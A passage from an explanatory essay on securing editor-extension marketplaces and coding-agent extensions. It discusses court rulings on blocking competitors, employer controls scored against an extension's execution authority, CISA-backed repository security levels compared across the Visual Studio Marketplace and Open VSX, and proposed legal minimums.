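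In a separate lawsuit by Epic over Android, a US judge ordered Google in October 2024 to admit other app stores. Google could set security requirements for them, but if anyone challenged a requirement, Google would have to prove that it was strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. The two companies later proposed other terms, so the order is more useful as an example of a legal test than as a guide to current law.

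A 2019 appeals ruling is closer to a marketplace blocking extensions. Malwarebytes, a security company, had flagged a competitor's programs as unwanted. The court held that the federal protection for companies that block harmful software does not cover blocking a competitor for anticompetitive reasons.

The Commission designated Microsoft a gatekeeper in 2023 for Windows and LinkedIn but not for the Visual Studio Marketplace, so the EU test does not bind the marketplace, though it is still a good way to judge the marketplace's rules. Checks for copied names would easily pass, because they serve a clear purpose and place little burden on honest publishers. The exemption from the update delay would probably fail, because a public standard open to every publisher would serve the same purpose. Microsoft would have to defend the ban on other editors as a commercial choice, because it isn't mainly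 a security rule.

Marketplaces can fairly object that having to justify every block in advance would slow them down, and that malware does most of its harm in the first hours. They should therefore be free to block first, as long as they explain the decision the same day and apply the same rule to their own products.

### What employers do for themselves

Companies can restrict extensions themselves without waiting for marketplaces or regulators. Brandes observes that individual developers often install VS Code extensions freely, while large organisations restrict them with private marketplaces or allowlists of permitted extensions. To decide when such controls are needed, he scores from 0 to 3 how exactly the company has identified the software, how well it controls the route by which the software arrives, and how quickly it can withdraw the software. Each score must be at least as high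 as the software's score on his scale of execution authority.

Suppose a developer at a company installs Cline from a public marketplace with automatic updates. Cline scores 2 for authority. It scores 1 for identity, because the code published under that name can change without the company's review, and probably 1 for route, because the developer chooses what to fetch. The company should not allow this. If it pins a tested version and serves it from a private marketplace, the identity and route scores both rise to 2. The company also needs a way to withdraw the extension quickly.

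If Cline's terminal is logged in to the company's live cloud account, Cline's authority rises to 3. The company would then need verified signatures or provenance, and an approval process with scanning and an audit log. It could instead remove the cloud login, which is cheaper. Brandes argues from cases and does not measure whether companies that follow the rule suffer fewer attacks, but clearly shows which control is missing.

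An allowlist is weaker if it approves publishers instead of versions, since a hijacked release comes from an approved publisher. Private marketplaces can also carry malware if administrators copy packages into them without checking.

Agents need their own settings. Anthropic, for example, lets administrators set rules for Claude Code that developers cannot override, such as a ban on certain commands or on the mode that skips permission prompts.

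These controls protect people who have an IT department. Many extensions have a lone maintainer without one, and attackers can reach a large company through a small project that its developers use. Employers' controls can therefore add to a marketplace's default protections but can't replace them.

### Common standards and legal minimums

*Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) sets out the security levels that CISA backed. They run from 0 (very little security) to 3 (advanced security) and cover login, publishing rights, general protections and the tools that install packages. Under these principles, every registry should be working towards at least level 1. The table compares four of the controls with what the two main marketplaces for VS Code extensions do.

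| Control | Level | Visual Studio Marketplace | Open VSX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing tokens limited to one package | 1 | No, as of early 2026 | No, as of early 2026 |
| Scans for known malware | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | 3 | Possible through Entra | Not in its publishing guide |
| Public log of changes | 3 | A list of removed extensions only | Preview version |

Both marketplaces have made progress on advanced controls but lack a basic one. A marketplace that announces a level 3 feature may still have a simple weakness, so a public score for each control would be more informative than a single grade.

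The levels are also incomplete for coding agents because they do not cover update delays, approval by a second person, enforced permissions or the prompts an agent loads after installation. They date from February 2024 and mainly concern libraries that developers build into their own software.

Voluntary standards can change quickly. Microsoft added its update delay within weeks of the Nx Console attack, while the Cyber Resilience Act will take more than three years from adoption to full effect. But companies can also ignore voluntary standards indefinitely. The levels called for malware scanning in February 2024, and Open VSX planned to start blocking suspicious uploads only in March 2026. Its small team and limited funding probably explain much of that delay, and a law would not have provided more staff or money.

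Legal minimums make most sense where a company's interests differ from its users'. A marketplace may prefer to say little about an attack, remove an extension without explanation, or favor its own agent, so the law should require prompt disclosure, reasons for removals with a right to appeal, and equal treatment of agents. Technical details such as the length of a delay or the method of signing should stay in standards, which experts can revise after each new kind of attack. Current EU rules cover disclosure by manufacturers and reasons for removals fairly well, but they don't clearly require a marketplace to disclose an attack on its own systems or to treat its own agent the same as others.

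Registries have begun to work together on the standards. OpenSSF's *Advancing Package Repository Security Through Collaboration* (2026) describes a February meeting of people from npm, Python's PyPI, Rust's crates.io and other registries. They agreed that not every project can or should meet the same requirements at the same time, which supports stricter rules for popular agents than for colour themes. The published list of participants includes no marketplace for editor extensions. Microsoft, the Eclipse Foundation and Cursor could join that work and draft the missing levels for extensions with independent publishers such as Cline's.
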